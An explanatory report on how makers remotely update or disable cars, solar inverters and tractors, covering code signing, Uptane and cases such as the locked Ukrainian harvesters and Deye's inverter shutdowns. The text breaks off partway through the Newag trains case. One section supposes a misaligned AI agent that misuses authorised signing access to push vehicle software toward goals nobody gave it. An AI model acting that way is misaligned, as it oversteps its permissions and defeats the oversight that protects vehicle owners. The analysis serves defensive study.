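# Remote disablement and over-the-air updates in vehicles, solar inverters and farm machinery

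## What are remote disablement and over-the-air updates, and why do makers use them?

Many cars, solar inverters and tractors keep a connection open to the company that built them. The company can use it to send an over-the-air (OTA) update, which is new software or settings delivered by mobile network or internet. Remote disablement is when a signal sent over the same connection stops the machine, prevents it from starting or removes functions. Other machines, including many new ones, can be updated only when a technician plugs in a cable.

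Two US recalls in early 2026 show the difference between updating a vehicle's software at a dealer and updating it over the air. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes the report that a maker files for each recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V038* (2026), Toyota described a software fault that could freeze or black out the reversing camera on 161,268 Tundra pickups. The fix was a software update, but owners had to take the truck to a dealer to get it. A month later, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V104* (2026), Ford reported a software fault in the module that runs a trailer's lights and, on some versions, its brakes. It affected 4,380,609 vehicles, about 27 times as many as Toyota's recall, and over half were F-150 pickups. Owners could get the new software over the air or at a dealer, and Ford (2026)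 expected the over-the-air update to be available to most vehicles from March 17 and to all of them by May.

Machines of the same brand can differ in whether the maker can reach them over the air (OTA). Singapore's transport authority says that its twenty buses from the Chinese maker Yutong have no OTA capability and that staff must update them on site through a wired connection. According to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean security-studies institute, the Norwegian operator Ruter tested a Yutong bus that the maker could reach over the air.

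### The parts involved

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that homes and grids use. It also regulates how much power flows out and disconnects when the grid's voltage or frequency is abnormal. For this reason, the International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) describes the inverter as the control point of a solar or battery installation. All of the world's solar capacity, almost 3 terawatts, depends on inverters.

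In a car or tractor, the nearest equivalent is the electronic control unit (ECU), a small computer that runs one or more functions, such as the engine, brakes, battery or parking camera. A modern vehicle contains dozens of ECUs. Firmware is the software stored in an ECU or inverter that runs its hardware.

Each machine connects to the vendor cloud, the maker's servers for monitoring, commanding and updating its machines. Most makers use a signing key, a long secret number, so that a machine can tell their software from a stranger's. The maker uses the key to attach a cryptographic signature to each piece of software (code signing), and the machine checks the signature with a matching public number. If the check passes, the software came from someone who had the key and nobody has altered it since. This keeps strangers out very well, but anyone who has the key can sign software for every machine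 of a given type.

### Four different powers

People often use the phrase "OTA capability" for several different abilities. RSIS, for example, uses it for any system that lets a device send and receive data remotely. That includes both a bus that reports its battery level and a bus whose maker can rewrite its battery software, which carry very different risks. It helps to distinguish between reading data, sending commands, changing settings or licences, and replacing the software.

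Reading data is the most common of these. A connected car can report where it goes and how its owner drives. Enphase, an American company, makes microinverters, small inverters that each serve a single solar panel. An Enphase executive said in IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* that the company's cloud contacts each one every five minutes. On farms, John Deere's machines send data to an online system called the Operations Center. John Deere's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2026) lists nearly 500 million "engaged acres", meaning acres on which a customer documented at least one field operation in the past twelve months. Reading data alone cannot stop a machine, but it shows whoever collects the data where each machine is and when its owner needs it most.

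A command makes the machine do something immediately. Tesla's Summon feature lets an owner move a car from outside it. General Motors' OnStar, a subscription service that links cars to the company, can slow a stolen vehicle while police follow it. Since 2020, South Australia has required new rooftop solar systems to have an agent who can switch them off remotely when the grid has more solar power than it can handle. In the best-known farm case, Deere machines that Russian troops had reportedly looted from a Ukrainian dealer were locked remotely in 2022. A command can only trigger functions the installed software already has, so a stop command works only if the software includes a stop function.

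Changes to settings and licences are subtler, because they alter how a machine behaves while its software stays the same. In the clearest example, Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric changed the behaviour of about 800,000 microinverters on Oahu in a single day in February 2015. Until then, the devices had followed standards that required them to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. On an island grid with a great deal of rooftop solar, this can make a disturbance worse. If a tree falls on a line and the frequency dips, thousands of systems shut down together and the frequency falls further. Enphase only had to send new parameters to keep the microinverters running through such disturbances. Someone with the same access could presumably have tightened the thresholds instead, so that the devices shut down at smaller disturbances.

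Licences work in a similar way. BMW Group sells functions such as extended navigation after a customer has bought the car, outright or for a fixed period, and treats these sales as separate from its software upgrades. John Deere (2026) offers packages that unlock more advanced automation on combine harvesters farmers already own, although such kits may include parts as well as a software unlock.

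Replacing the software is the broadest power. The Ford recall used it narrowly, for one fix to one module. By contrast, BMW Group says that at the end of 2024 more than nine million of its vehicles could take updates "in every respect", including the drivetrain and the safety systems. Deere dealers can load new software into a tractor's controllers through its mobile connection, and inverter makers routinely send out new firmware. Whoever can replace firmware can usually gain the other three powers, since new software can collect new data, accept new commands or ignore old settings. It can also leave the device unable to start, which engineers call bricking. New software cannot add hardware, however. Even with their new settings, Hawaii's microinverters could not produce the "reactive" power that helps hold a local line's voltage steady, and Enphase planned to build that ability into its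 next generation of devices.

Physical design can limit what remote commands and updates can affect. If the computer with the modem has no path to the brakes, new software on that computer will not reach the brakes. Whether such a path exists matters more than whether the system is labelled "OTA", and makers and inspectors sometimes disagree about it.

### Why the channels exist

Safety recalls are the reason makers give most readily for over-the-air updates, and it is a good one. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 73.4% for vehicle recalls begun in 2024, so about a quarter of the vehicles in a typical recall remain unrepaired more than a year later. An over-the-air fix removes the need for an appointment, but the customer may still have to act. BMW Group's *10 million and counting* describes upgrades that are sent to the car over the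 air but that the customer must then start.

NHTSA found that recalls fixed wholly or partly over the air covered 6.8 million US vehicles in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. Tesla accounted for three quarters of the 2024 total and Ford for more than half of the 2025 total. A car covered by two of these recalls presumably counts twice, so the totals are a better measure of repairs than of cars. Dealers still install some software updates. In October 2025, for example, Toyota recalled 1,024,407 vehicles over a reversing-camera fault, and NHTSA (2025) listed the remedy as a software update by dealers.

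The same reasoning applies to security fixes, which are more urgent because a flaw that researchers or criminals have found stays open until the new software is installed. After two researchers showed in 2015 that they could take control of a Jeep remotely, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and posted USB sticks to their owners. A maker with a working OTA channel can fix such a flaw in days. But the channel can also give attackers a way in. The IEA lists manufacturers' software updates among the routes by which malicious code could reach an inverter.

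Theft recovery and loan enforcement both depend on disabling the vehicle. OnStar's slowdown function is meant for stolen cars. Some American lenders who serve borrowers with poor credit fit a device that keeps the engine from starting when payments fall behind. The two methods are technically nearly the same, but the lender's device works against the borrower, while OnStar's function helps the owner and the police.

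Remote updates appeal to grid operators because they are fast and save money. Enphase estimated in a press release that the Hawaiian change saved tens of millions of dollars because nobody had to send crews to adjust the settings by hand. The order of magnitude is plausible for equipment on tens of thousands of roofs. The executive who spoke to IEEE Spectrum said the systems involved could deliver up to 140 megawatts, nearly as much as the state's largest conventional power plant.

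Makers also use these systems to make money. General Motors expects gross margins of about 70% on OnStar and Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, far more than a carmaker earns on cars. Subscription Insider's *GM Builds a $3 Billion OnStar Business as Vehicle Subscriptions Gain Scale* (2026) put OnStar's expected revenue for 2026 at more than $3 billion. Deere's chief executive names software subscriptions among the company's priorities for growth up to 2030. Companies can also add new products to connected machines they have already sold. In spring 2026, General Motors announced that it would bring Google's Gemini, a conversational AI assistant, to about 4 million vehicles already on US roads (S&P Global, 2026).

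Paid features deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments about safety, because they give makers a steady commercial reason to keep a remote channel open for the life of the machine. To rent out a function, a company must be able to switch it off when the customer stops paying, so its business model includes a limited form of remote disablement. A maker that only wanted to repair faults could make do with a channel that opens occasionally, with the owner's consent.

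### How many machines are connected

No official body publishes a single count, and the makers' figures measure different things.

General Motors' *Q4 2025 Letter to Shareholders* (2026) reports 12 million OnStar subscribers worldwide, more than 620,000 of them with Super Cruise. The company expects close to 13 million by the end of 2026. These figures exclude cars whose subscriptions have lapsed, though their modems may still work. BMW's figure of nine million covers cars that can take a full software update, whether or not anyone pays for a service.

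For inverters, Enphase (2026) reported in July that it had shipped about 89.4 million microinverters and that about 5.3 million of its systems were in place in over 165 countries, which implies about 17 microinverters per system. The number of systems is probably the better guide to how many separate sites the company's cloud can reach, and the number of microinverters to how many devices would respond, though some of those shipped will have failed or never gone online. Enphase is one of many makers, and it is not based in China, which has around 80% of the world's capacity for making solar and battery inverters. The IEA says that modern inverters are "usually" connected to the internet or other networks but gives no figure.

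For farm machinery, John Deere reports 1 million connected machines, including construction equipment. About 409,000 people use its digital tools each month. The farm fleet is much smaller than the car fleets, but a combine that stops during the few weeks of harvest is harder to do without than most cars.

All these are company figures, and companies like to report growth. Even with a generous discount, single firms can reach machines in the millions.

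### Compromised systems and misaligned AI systems

A compromised system is one that someone else has taken over, such as a criminal with a stolen password, a foreign intelligence service, or an employee who abuses legitimate access. Carmakers acknowledge this possibility in their legal disclosures. In the *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders*, General Motors' chief executive, Barra (2026), listed cyberattacks on connected vehicles and breaches of in-vehicle systems among 28 risks to the business. Companies publish such lists as a legal precaution, so they are not evidence that an attack has happened.

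A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could misuse software updates without breaking in. Suppose a maker gives an AI agent the access it needs to write and release vehicle software, and the agent uses that access for a goal nobody gave it. There would be no intrusion to detect, because every login would be genuine. This case is hypothetical, and its likelihood depends mostly on evidence about AI systems rather than about the machines being updated.

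An inverter can check whether a command came through the right server, and a vehicle's electronic control unit can check whether new firmware has a valid signature, but neither can check why someone sent the command or update. An intruder who holds the signing key passes these checks, and so does an AI system that the maker has authorised to use the key. The harm depends on who or what can command many machines at once, and on whether a second person or an independent limit can block harmful commands.

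Remote updates can affect far more machines at once than ordinary theft or sabotage. Someone who copies a key fob gets one car, and an owner's Summon command moves one Tesla. In Hawaii, a company with good intentions and the utility's agreement sent parameters to 800,000 devices within a day, and wrong parameters would have reached them just as fast.

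## How does a command or update travel from the maker to the machine?

Carmakers buy many of their electronic control units (ECUs) from suppliers, who often write the software too. An update to a car's brake software may therefore start at a supplier and pass through the carmaker before it reaches the car. At each stage, people and computers rely on others' earlier work. The harm a failure can do depends largely on the stage where it happens.

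### A car update, step by step

Programmers write the source code, and a build server turns it into an image, the file of machine instructions that the ECU will run. The carmaker has to trust the programmers, the system that stores their code and the build server. Someone who controls any of these can add their own instructions, and the result will look like the maker's work at every later step.

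The maker then tests the update. ISO's *Road vehicles — Software update engineering*, an international standard for organising updates, covers identifying the target vehicles, assembling the package, testing it and approving its release. UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), on vehicle software updates, requires makers to keep records. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained in a presentation that these must include each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it touches anything covered by the vehicle's official approval. Customers will find ordinary mistakes that testers miss, but testers are even less likely to catch deliberately hidden code, because it can stay inactive until a date or signal that never comes up in a test.

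The image then needs a signature. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, separates the developer, who submits the code, from the signer, who holds the signing key. The signer checks that the developer is authorized to request a signature, and two or more trusted people may have to approve the request. Anyone who steals the key, or gets the signer to sign the wrong file, can pass off their own software as the maker's.

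The maker uploads the signed image to its update servers. An intruder on those servers cannot alter the image without invalidating its signature, but can still delete it, withhold it or offer an older image with a flaw that the maker has since fixed.

Next, the maker's system assigns the image to particular vehicles. Two cars of the same model may contain different ECUs, so the system looks up each car in a database of parts and installed software. A mistake here can send good software to the wrong hardware or combine versions that do not work together. The maker also decides whether to release the image to a small group of cars first (a staged rollout) or to all of them at once.

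The car downloads the image over a mobile network or Wi-Fi. Someone who controls the connection can block or slow the download, and can read the image if the maker has not encrypted it. The car checks the signature before installing anything. Without this check, anyone able to send the car a file could run their own software on it.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Software update over the air using mobile cellular network* (2025), a draft report on updates to a real vehicle, describes an ECU that writes new software into an inactive bank of memory, beside the software in use, while the vehicle is on. After the driver switches the vehicle off, the ECU changes to the new software if the user agrees. An ECU with only one memory bank has to erase the old software first, so losing power during the update can brick it. Zastrow explained that Regulation 156 addresses this risk by allowing an over-the-air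 update only when the vehicle has enough power to finish it, and by requiring that the vehicle be able to restore the earlier version if the update fails.

Finally, each ECU reports which version it is running and signs the report with its own key. A false report could leave the maker believing that a fault has been fixed when it has not. Checking these reports takes a lot of computing. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce this computing, gives the example of a car with 100 ECUs, for which the maker's server must verify 100 signatures every time the car checks in.

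### What a signature proves

The maker's secret signing key is called the private key, and the matching number that machines use to check signatures is called the public key. To sign an image, the signer's computer first reduces the file to a short fingerprint called a hash, which changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The computer then uses the private key and the hash to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits the file, but they cannot use that key to work out the private key or sign another file.

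The maker installs its public key at the factory so that the car has the right one from the start. If an attacker could replace that key, the car would accept the attacker's software and reject the maker's. Signatures also depend on sound mathematics. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

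A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved this exact file, but the file can still contain malicious code. The best-known example involves SolarWinds, an American software company unrelated to solar power. Companies and governments use its Orion program to monitor their computer networks, and in 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden a backdoor in Orion's signed updates.

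According to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*, the backdoor had almost 4,000 lines of code. The intruders had apparently practised as early as October 2019 by inserting empty pieces of code. Microsoft concluded that they probably added the backdoor early in the build, before SolarWinds signed the finished file. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the malicious file was signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate, so the intruders did not have to forge a signature.

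Cooper and colleagues list the signing of malicious code as a separate threat from the theft of a key. Locking up the key prevents theft, but to keep malicious code from being signed, someone who understands the code has to review it first and be free to reject it.

A signature alone also doesn't show how old an image is. A genuine three-year-old image with a well-known flaw still passes the signature check.

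### Uptane

Carmakers have to balance convenience and security when they decide how to store signing keys. Only an automated system can decide what software each of several million cars should receive, and it needs a signing key that it can use at any hour. But anyone who breaks into that system can use the key as well. Keeping the key in a safe makes it much harder to steal, but then the system can't use it to respond whenever a car requests an update.

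Uptane, a 2016 open design for vehicle updates, handles this with both kinds of key. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) traces it to an earlier design for ordinary computers, The Update Framework, and reports that its adoption has grown since. *zk-ScalHard* calls it the current industry standard. Uptane is a set of published rules, so each carmaker has to build or buy its own version.

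Under the Uptane standard, the maker runs two repositories, which are collections of files on servers. The Image repository holds the approved software images, with a signed description of each. People run it and might add images every two weeks or once a month. They should keep its most important keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The Director repository selects what each car should install. It is automated and uses online keys to sign new instructions every time a car checks for updates.

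The car's main ECU compares both repositories' descriptions of each image and rejects the image if they do not match. The Director can therefore choose only software that people have already approved, and the Image repository cannot send software to a car unless the Director selects it.

Each repository divides its signing among four roles:

- **Targets** signs the descriptions of the images, including each one's hash and size.
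- **Snapshot** signs a list of the descriptions that belong to the same release, which makes it harder to mix parts of different releases.
- **Timestamp** signs a short notice of the latest release. On the Director, this notice should expire after about a day, so an attacker cannot go on hiding a new release by repeating an old notice.
- **Root** signs the list of keys that the roles may use, and can cancel a stolen key.

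One signature should not be enough for the most powerful keys. Uptane's deployment guide, offered as "advice, not gospel", suggests that if eight administrators hold Root keys, at least five should have to sign. Its example for Targets in the Image repository is three signatures out of four. Extra keys would not help with the Director's online roles, because an intruder on the server could use them all.

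A thief who has only the Director's online keys can withhold a safety fix or send a car genuine images that do not work together, but cannot get the main ECU to accept their own software. A thief who has a supplier's key and controls the Image repository may be able to publish malicious software, but would also need the Director to get it into cars.

Some small ECUs are too slow to check more than one signature, so Uptane allows them to check only the Director's instructions. An attacker who had the Director's Targets key and could send messages on the car's internal network could make such an ECU install malicious software. These ECUs also have no fully secure way to cancel a stolen key.

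An update may also need fewer approvals than the examples suggest. A carmaker can let a supplier sign its own images, and the guide sets a minimum of one signature for a supplier, with a second key as a spare. One person at the supplier could then sign a new brake image, although the carmaker would still have to add it to the repository and assign it to cars. The guide recommends more signatures where a stolen supplier key would put more ECUs at risk.

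Recovering from an attack can be slow, even though updates are fast. If someone steals the carmaker's own keys to the Image repository, they may be able to attack every vehicle. In that case, the guide recommends updating all the vehicles manually, for example at dealerships, because a maker cannot easily be sure that it has repaired a compromised ECU remotely.

Uptane's designers assume that an attacker may control either repository, but not both. Uptane is not designed to address malware inside an approved package or attacks on the build system, so on its own it would not have stopped an attack like the one on SolarWinds. Makers can combine it with in-toto, a system for verifying the steps used to produce software.

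*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes UniSUF, another design for vehicle updates. It divides the maker's work among separate components for storing the keys, writing the download instructions and writing the installation instructions.

This separation helps only if the maker maintains it in practice. If the same few administrators, or one automated system, can log in to every part, a single stolen or misused account could defeat it. Popular Science's *US government updates cybersecurity recommendations for vehicles* reported that NHTSA urged carmakers to consider threats from insiders as well as compromised servers.

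### Inverters: control without new software

Uptane covers only software updates. When an owner unlocks a car with a phone app, the command goes through the maker's cloud and the car's modem, and nobody has to approve a new software image. Much of the remote control of solar inverters works the same way.

Code signing protects updates, but a command or a changed setting leaves the software as it was, so both need protection of their own.

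Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025) describes a typical home solar system. The inverter connects to the internet through a small communication device, often called a data logger or dongle, although some inverters have a connection built in. The data logger sends measurements to the vendor cloud, through which the maker can control and update the inverter. The owner uses a phone app, which mostly works through the cloud but may connect directly to the inverter during set-up.

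Installers often have more control over a solar system than its owner does. Solarman, a Chinese company, runs one of the largest platforms for monitoring and managing solar systems, with more than two million active installations by its own count. According to Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second*, an ordinary Solarman account shows only how much electricity the system produces and uses, but an installation company's business account can control devices and change voltage, frequency and other grid settings.

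The company whose brand is on an inverter does not always run its cloud service. Solarman licenses parts of its platform to other manufacturers. Trend Micro's *Distributed Energy Generation Gateway (In)Security* found that Sol-Ark, an American brand, had outsourced its energy management system to a Chinese company and was sending data to servers in China.

Suppose an installer wants to switch off a customer's system before a repair. The installer logs in to the cloud and selects the system. The cloud checks the account's permissions and sends a stop command to the data logger, which passes it on to the inverter. The inverter stops producing power. Its software has not changed, so the software's signature is still valid.

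Someone with the same access can also cut output by changing the inverter's settings, which can go unnoticed for much longer than a stop command. They can lower the inverter's maximum output, or narrow the range of voltage and frequency within which it stays connected. If that range is narrower than the grid's normal fluctuations, the inverter will keep disconnecting even though nothing in it is broken. With a slightly wider range, the inverter may work normally until the next grid disturbance, when every inverter with the same setting could disconnect together.

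In a single day in 2015, Enphase changed the settings on microinverters that made up about 60% of the distributed solar capacity on Oahu, Hawaii, an Enphase executive told IEEE Spectrum. The new settings reached each device through the building's own power lines, which Enphase already used for monitoring.

Remote access to a solar inverter does not always allow full control of it. In SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), the engineering company DNV assumed that anyone with remote access to an inverter could start and stop it, change its output, load new settings and update its software. DNV based this on the weak access controls it had found at solar sites, but acknowledged that the assumption would not fit every installation. In 2023, Trend Micro compared five brands and found that the cloud could control devices from Enphase, Outback and Victron but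 not from Phocos. It could not tell whether the cloud could control Sol-Ark devices.

Makers could require signatures on commands and settings too. This would stop strangers from forging them on the network, but the cloud would have to sign automatically whenever someone with the right account asked, so anyone who stole an installer's account could still send commands with valid signatures. A fixed limit inside the inverter would probably protect it better, such as a limit on how far any remote message could narrow the frequency range.

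New firmware can also reach an inverter with far fewer checks than Uptane requires for a car. When Trend Micro asked Sol-Ark's customer service for an update, an employee asked for identifying numbers and then started the update remotely. One employee's decision seemed to be enough, though Sol-Ark may have had internal checks that the researchers could not see. The data logger then fetched the firmware from a server in Hong Kong over an unencrypted connection. Trend Micro warned that an attacker who could interfere with this process might brick the inverter or install malicious firmware. Intruders at Polish energy sites later exploited devices that failed to verify firmware.

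Many large solar parks work differently. According to Forescout, industrial systems do not always connect to a maker's cloud, and engineers in a utility's control centre may operate them instead. This affects estimates of how much power makers can control through their clouds, because industrial installations can produce a large share of solar power. In the Netherlands, they produce about 57% of it.

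### Tractors: the dealer in the middle

A modern tractor usually has a telematics modem, a small box with a mobile connection that links the machine's internal network to the maker. It sends the tractor's location, engine hours, fuel use and fault codes to an online portal. In John Deere's portal, the Operations Center, farmers also keep field maps and harvest records. CNH and AGCO, two other large makers, run similar services.

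Farmers can send some commands themselves. For example, a farmer can use a phone to start and stop the autonomous tractor that Deere presented in 2022. The maker can also affect a tractor without changing its software, by ending a service that the tractor relies on. The most precise automatic steering uses a correction signal that farmers often pay for by subscription. Without the signal, the tractor still drives, but its automatic steering is less accurate.

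Software for the engine, transmission and other ECUs often goes through a dealer. A technician opens the maker's service program (Deere's is Service ADVISOR), which identifies the tractor, reads its fault codes and obtains the right software from the maker. The technician can connect by cable or, on suitable machines, remotely through the modem. For a remote installation, someone normally has to park the tractor and accept the software change in the cab.

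The dealer can act as a check, because a technician who knows the farm may notice that an update makes no sense for that machine. But each technician also has an account that someone could steal, and the permissions the maker has given that account determine how many tractors the thief could reach. A careful maker would limit each dealer to its own customers and require extra approval for changes to many machines at once.

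Owners have less control over the software than dealers do. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere, arguing that the company unlawfully kept its fully functional repair software for authorised dealers. A farmer without that software may be able to refuse an update, but cannot easily check what an installed update changed or go back to the previous version.

Regulation 156 covers farm tractors as well as cars and trucks. Uptane's designers intended it mainly for cars, trucks and motorcycles. They think the design could suit other ground vehicles, but they do not mention tractors. Tractor makers publish little about how they sign software or how many people must approve a release, so it is hard to compare their security with Uptane's.

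### How the three compare

The table compares a software update for a car, a command or setting for an inverter, and a dealer's software update for a tractor. The tractor entries are estimates based on how the process works.

| | Car: software update | Inverter: command or setting | Tractor: update through a dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approvals needed** | Ideally several people's signatures; possibly one for a supplier's software | Often one account with the right permissions | The maker's release, a dealer's technician and usually the operator |
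| **Time to reach the whole fleet** | Weeks or months in a cautious rollout; perhaps days if the maker hurries | A day for 800,000 devices in Hawaii | Probably months, because dealers work machine by machine |
| **Can the owner refuse?** | Often, or at least delay it | Seldom asked, but can usually disconnect the data logger | Usually |

A carmaker's caution can delay an update more than the technology does. Ford, for example, planned to release its 2026 trailer-module fix in stages between March and May. The maker can send updates at any time or set how often cars check for them, and according to Uptane's guide the two methods differ little in practice. Some cars will still go without an update for a long time because they are offline. Tractors have the same problem in fields with poor mobile coverage, and in January 2024 Deere announced an agreement with SpaceX to connect its machines by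 satellite.

The owner's right to refuse an update is less clear than the table suggests. Regulation 156 requires that the maker be able to inform the user before an over-the-air update, as Zastrow noted, but informing is different from asking for consent. The process in ISO's draft includes asking for consent. An inverter's owner can disconnect the data logger, but then loses the monitoring app and any security fixes. In places such as South Australia, where new rooftop systems must allow remote switch-off, disconnecting it may also break the rules.

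Remote commands to cars and tractors are more like the inverter column than the update columns, because they need no new software and often no consent from whoever has the machine. When Deere tractors and combines looted from Ukraine were reportedly locked in 2022, the people holding them did not have to accept anything in the cab.

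## When have makers, dealers or lenders disabled machines, on purpose or by mistake?

The best-known remote lock on farm machinery involved machines looted from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, a southern Ukrainian city that Russian forces had occupied since early March 2022. Most of what the public knows about it comes from one witness, a Ukrainian businessman in the area. Fylyppov and Lister reported his account for CNN at the start of May 2022, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, and did not name him for safety reasons.

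According to this contact, the troops began with two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Over the next few weeks they took everything else, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. Rival groups of soldiers came, some in the morning and some in the evening. Camera footage showed a white "Z", the symbol of the invasion, painted on one of the flatbed trucks. Some of the machines went only as far as a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS tracked them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. The contact said the thieves could not turn the harvesters on when they got them there, because somebody had locked them remotely.

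The contact's quoted words are only about the harvesters, but retellings often describe all 27 machines as disabled in Chechnya. A seeder has no engine to lock, since a tractor pulls it. In *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, Reichenberger's (2022) report for the farm news service DTN, a caption says the lock disabled "some of the equipment", but the text says all 27 machines went to Chechnya and failed there.

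### Who locked the harvesters?

CNN's report does not say who sent the lock, and other outlets gave different answers. Farm Equipment, an American trade magazine, credited the dealership. Babel's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* credited "the owners", which probably also means the dealership, since the machines were its stock. Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the manufacturer. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) first credited "unidentified Ukrainians" and later the dealership, but also quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who assumed Deere had done it. The Drive (2022) noted that none of the reports it had seen named anyone. It asked John Deere but had no answer by the time it published, and DTN also got no answer from the manufacturers it approached.

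DW, the German broadcaster, found that the dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook several times over the previous two months. The posts listed John Deere harvesters and machinery from Väderstad, a Swedish maker of seeders and other towed equipment. Väderstad commented on the posts that the machines had been locked remotely. This comment is the only evidence besides CNN's contact. It is weak evidence, and it is unclear which machines the company meant, but Väderstad did make some of the stolen equipment.

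If Agrotek could lock the harvesters itself, a dealer's account is enough to stop a machine hundreds of miles away, and a maker has many dealers. If the dealer had to ask Deere, fewer people can lock machines, but each can presumably reach many more of them. DW also mentions geofencing, a virtual boundary that a machine is not supposed to cross. Crossing it can trigger an alarm or a lock, so it is possible that nobody sent a command on the day.

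The technical explanations in the press don't settle this either. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors* traces the lock to VIN-locking, a practice started by carmakers that gives only authorised technicians the codes to work on a machine's internal network. This explains why a thief could not easily undo a lock, but not how machines in Chechnya came to be locked.

It is also unclear how well the lock held. In May 2022 the harvesters were reportedly standing idle on a farm near Grozny, and CNN's contact thought the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it. Some experts told DW that this could work. Tools for the job already existed, as American farmers had been buying cracked Ukrainian copies of Deere's service software to repair their own tractors. CNN's contact added that the harvesters would still fetch some money as spare parts if they never ran again.

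### Inverters sold in the wrong country

Few people objected to locking a thief out of a stolen harvester, but a case in November 2024 affected people who had paid for their equipment. From about 15 November, a number of solar inverters from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, stopped working and showed an error message.

*Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the German technology blog BornCity, describes a photograph of the inverter's screen. The message on the screen said that the inverter was not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, and gave a contact for each country.

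Deye builds inverters that the American company Sol-Ark sells under its own name. BornCity reports that Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell them in the US since 2018, following an article on the solar website solarboi that apparently drew on court documents. Other firms still imported inverters with Deye's own label and sold them to Americans. Installers call this the grey market, because the goods are genuine but the seller has no right to sell them there. Some buyers seem not to have known what they were buying. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, an installer who writes as solarken passed on reports from owners who believed they had bought Sol-Ark units from ordinary American distributors. Other installers on the forum replied that these were grey-market Deyes, not counterfeits. None of them claimed to have seen an affected unit.

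Sol-Ark told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had done nothing wrong and had no control over what Deye did. It said the inverters were not its products, even though the message on the screen suggested that it could provide warranty service for them. According to a correction BornCity added to its post, no Sol-Ark inverter was affected and nothing indicates that Deye can shut one down. Later in the post, BornCity argues that Deye can bypass Sol-Ark's platform, but the correction weakens that claim.

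Deye told heise online that it "has not remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way." It said that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message. The message appears automatically when an inverter fails one of its regular authorisation checks. Deye gave safety as the reason, saying that products without certification from UL, an American product-safety organisation, could be dangerous to use in the US. Its contracts forbid distributors to sell such products there.

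The denial may be true in the narrow sense that no employee sent a stop command that week, but Deye wrote the check, put it in the inverters and decided what would count as authorised. It is unclear how an inverter determines that it has failed the check. If it queries a Deye server, whoever edits the list on that server can switch off customers' inverters, even if nobody intervenes at the moment of the shutdown. BornCity interprets Sol-Ark's statement as saying that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If that is right, a server was probably involved, and a reader quoted on the blog guessed that Deye had used serial numbers and sales lists to choose the devices. If the check runs entirely inside the inverter, the rule was either there before the owner bought it or added later in an update. Solarken had heard that a firmware update was responsible.

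The safety explanation also doesn't fit the message well, because a warning about an uncertified product would not need to direct American owners to Sol-Ark. EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters in the US and stood to gain from publicizing the affair, said that messages on the devices mentioned exclusivity agreements. It seems more likely that Deye wanted to protect Sol-Ark's territory, although it may also have cared about certification.

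Nobody has established how many inverters stopped, or where. Deye said that no other region was affected, but BornCity collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. The post's title also lists Britain and Pakistan, but its only evidence for them is that the message named them. A German with a house in Costa Rica commented under the post that a European model there had shut down too. The owner went 16 days without electricity, and therefore without running water, before Deye supplied an unlock code. After entering it, the owner found different firmware on the inverter and needed Deye's help again to install the newest version. If this single, unverified comment is accurate, the shutdown reached well beyond a sales dispute in the United States and involved a change of software.

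The code suggests that the inverter was undamaged and that Deye could turn it back on whenever it chose. Deye advised other owners to contact it or the seller about regulatory approval. Sol-Ark, the authorised seller, offered them equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of December 2024, so a household could restore its power by buying a second inverter.

Deye had already stopped inverters in Germany, with a much better safety argument. In 2023 it emerged that its microinverters for "balcony power plants", small solar kits that people plug in at home, lacked a protective relay required by German rules. Deye offered a free add-on box containing the relay. Some owners did not install it, and they set their home routers to block the addresses of Deye's update servers to keep out new firmware. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, the updates then apparently came from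 other addresses and installed themselves anyway. Updated inverters without the relay stopped feeding in power. They worked again after owners fitted the box, in some cases not until the next day.

In this case the maker was enforcing a real safety standard, and the fix was free. But the owners had tried to refuse the update and failed. Blocking a few known addresses on a home router is evidently a weak defence against a maker that can change servers.

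### Locks written in advance

Polish trains are the best-documented example of a machine that stops itself without a message from outside. In 2022 SPS, an independent workshop, was overhauling Impuls electric trains for Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator. Newag, which built the trains, had wanted the contract but lost it to SPS. When SPS reassembled the first trains, their computers showed no faults, but the trains would not move. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, to find out why.

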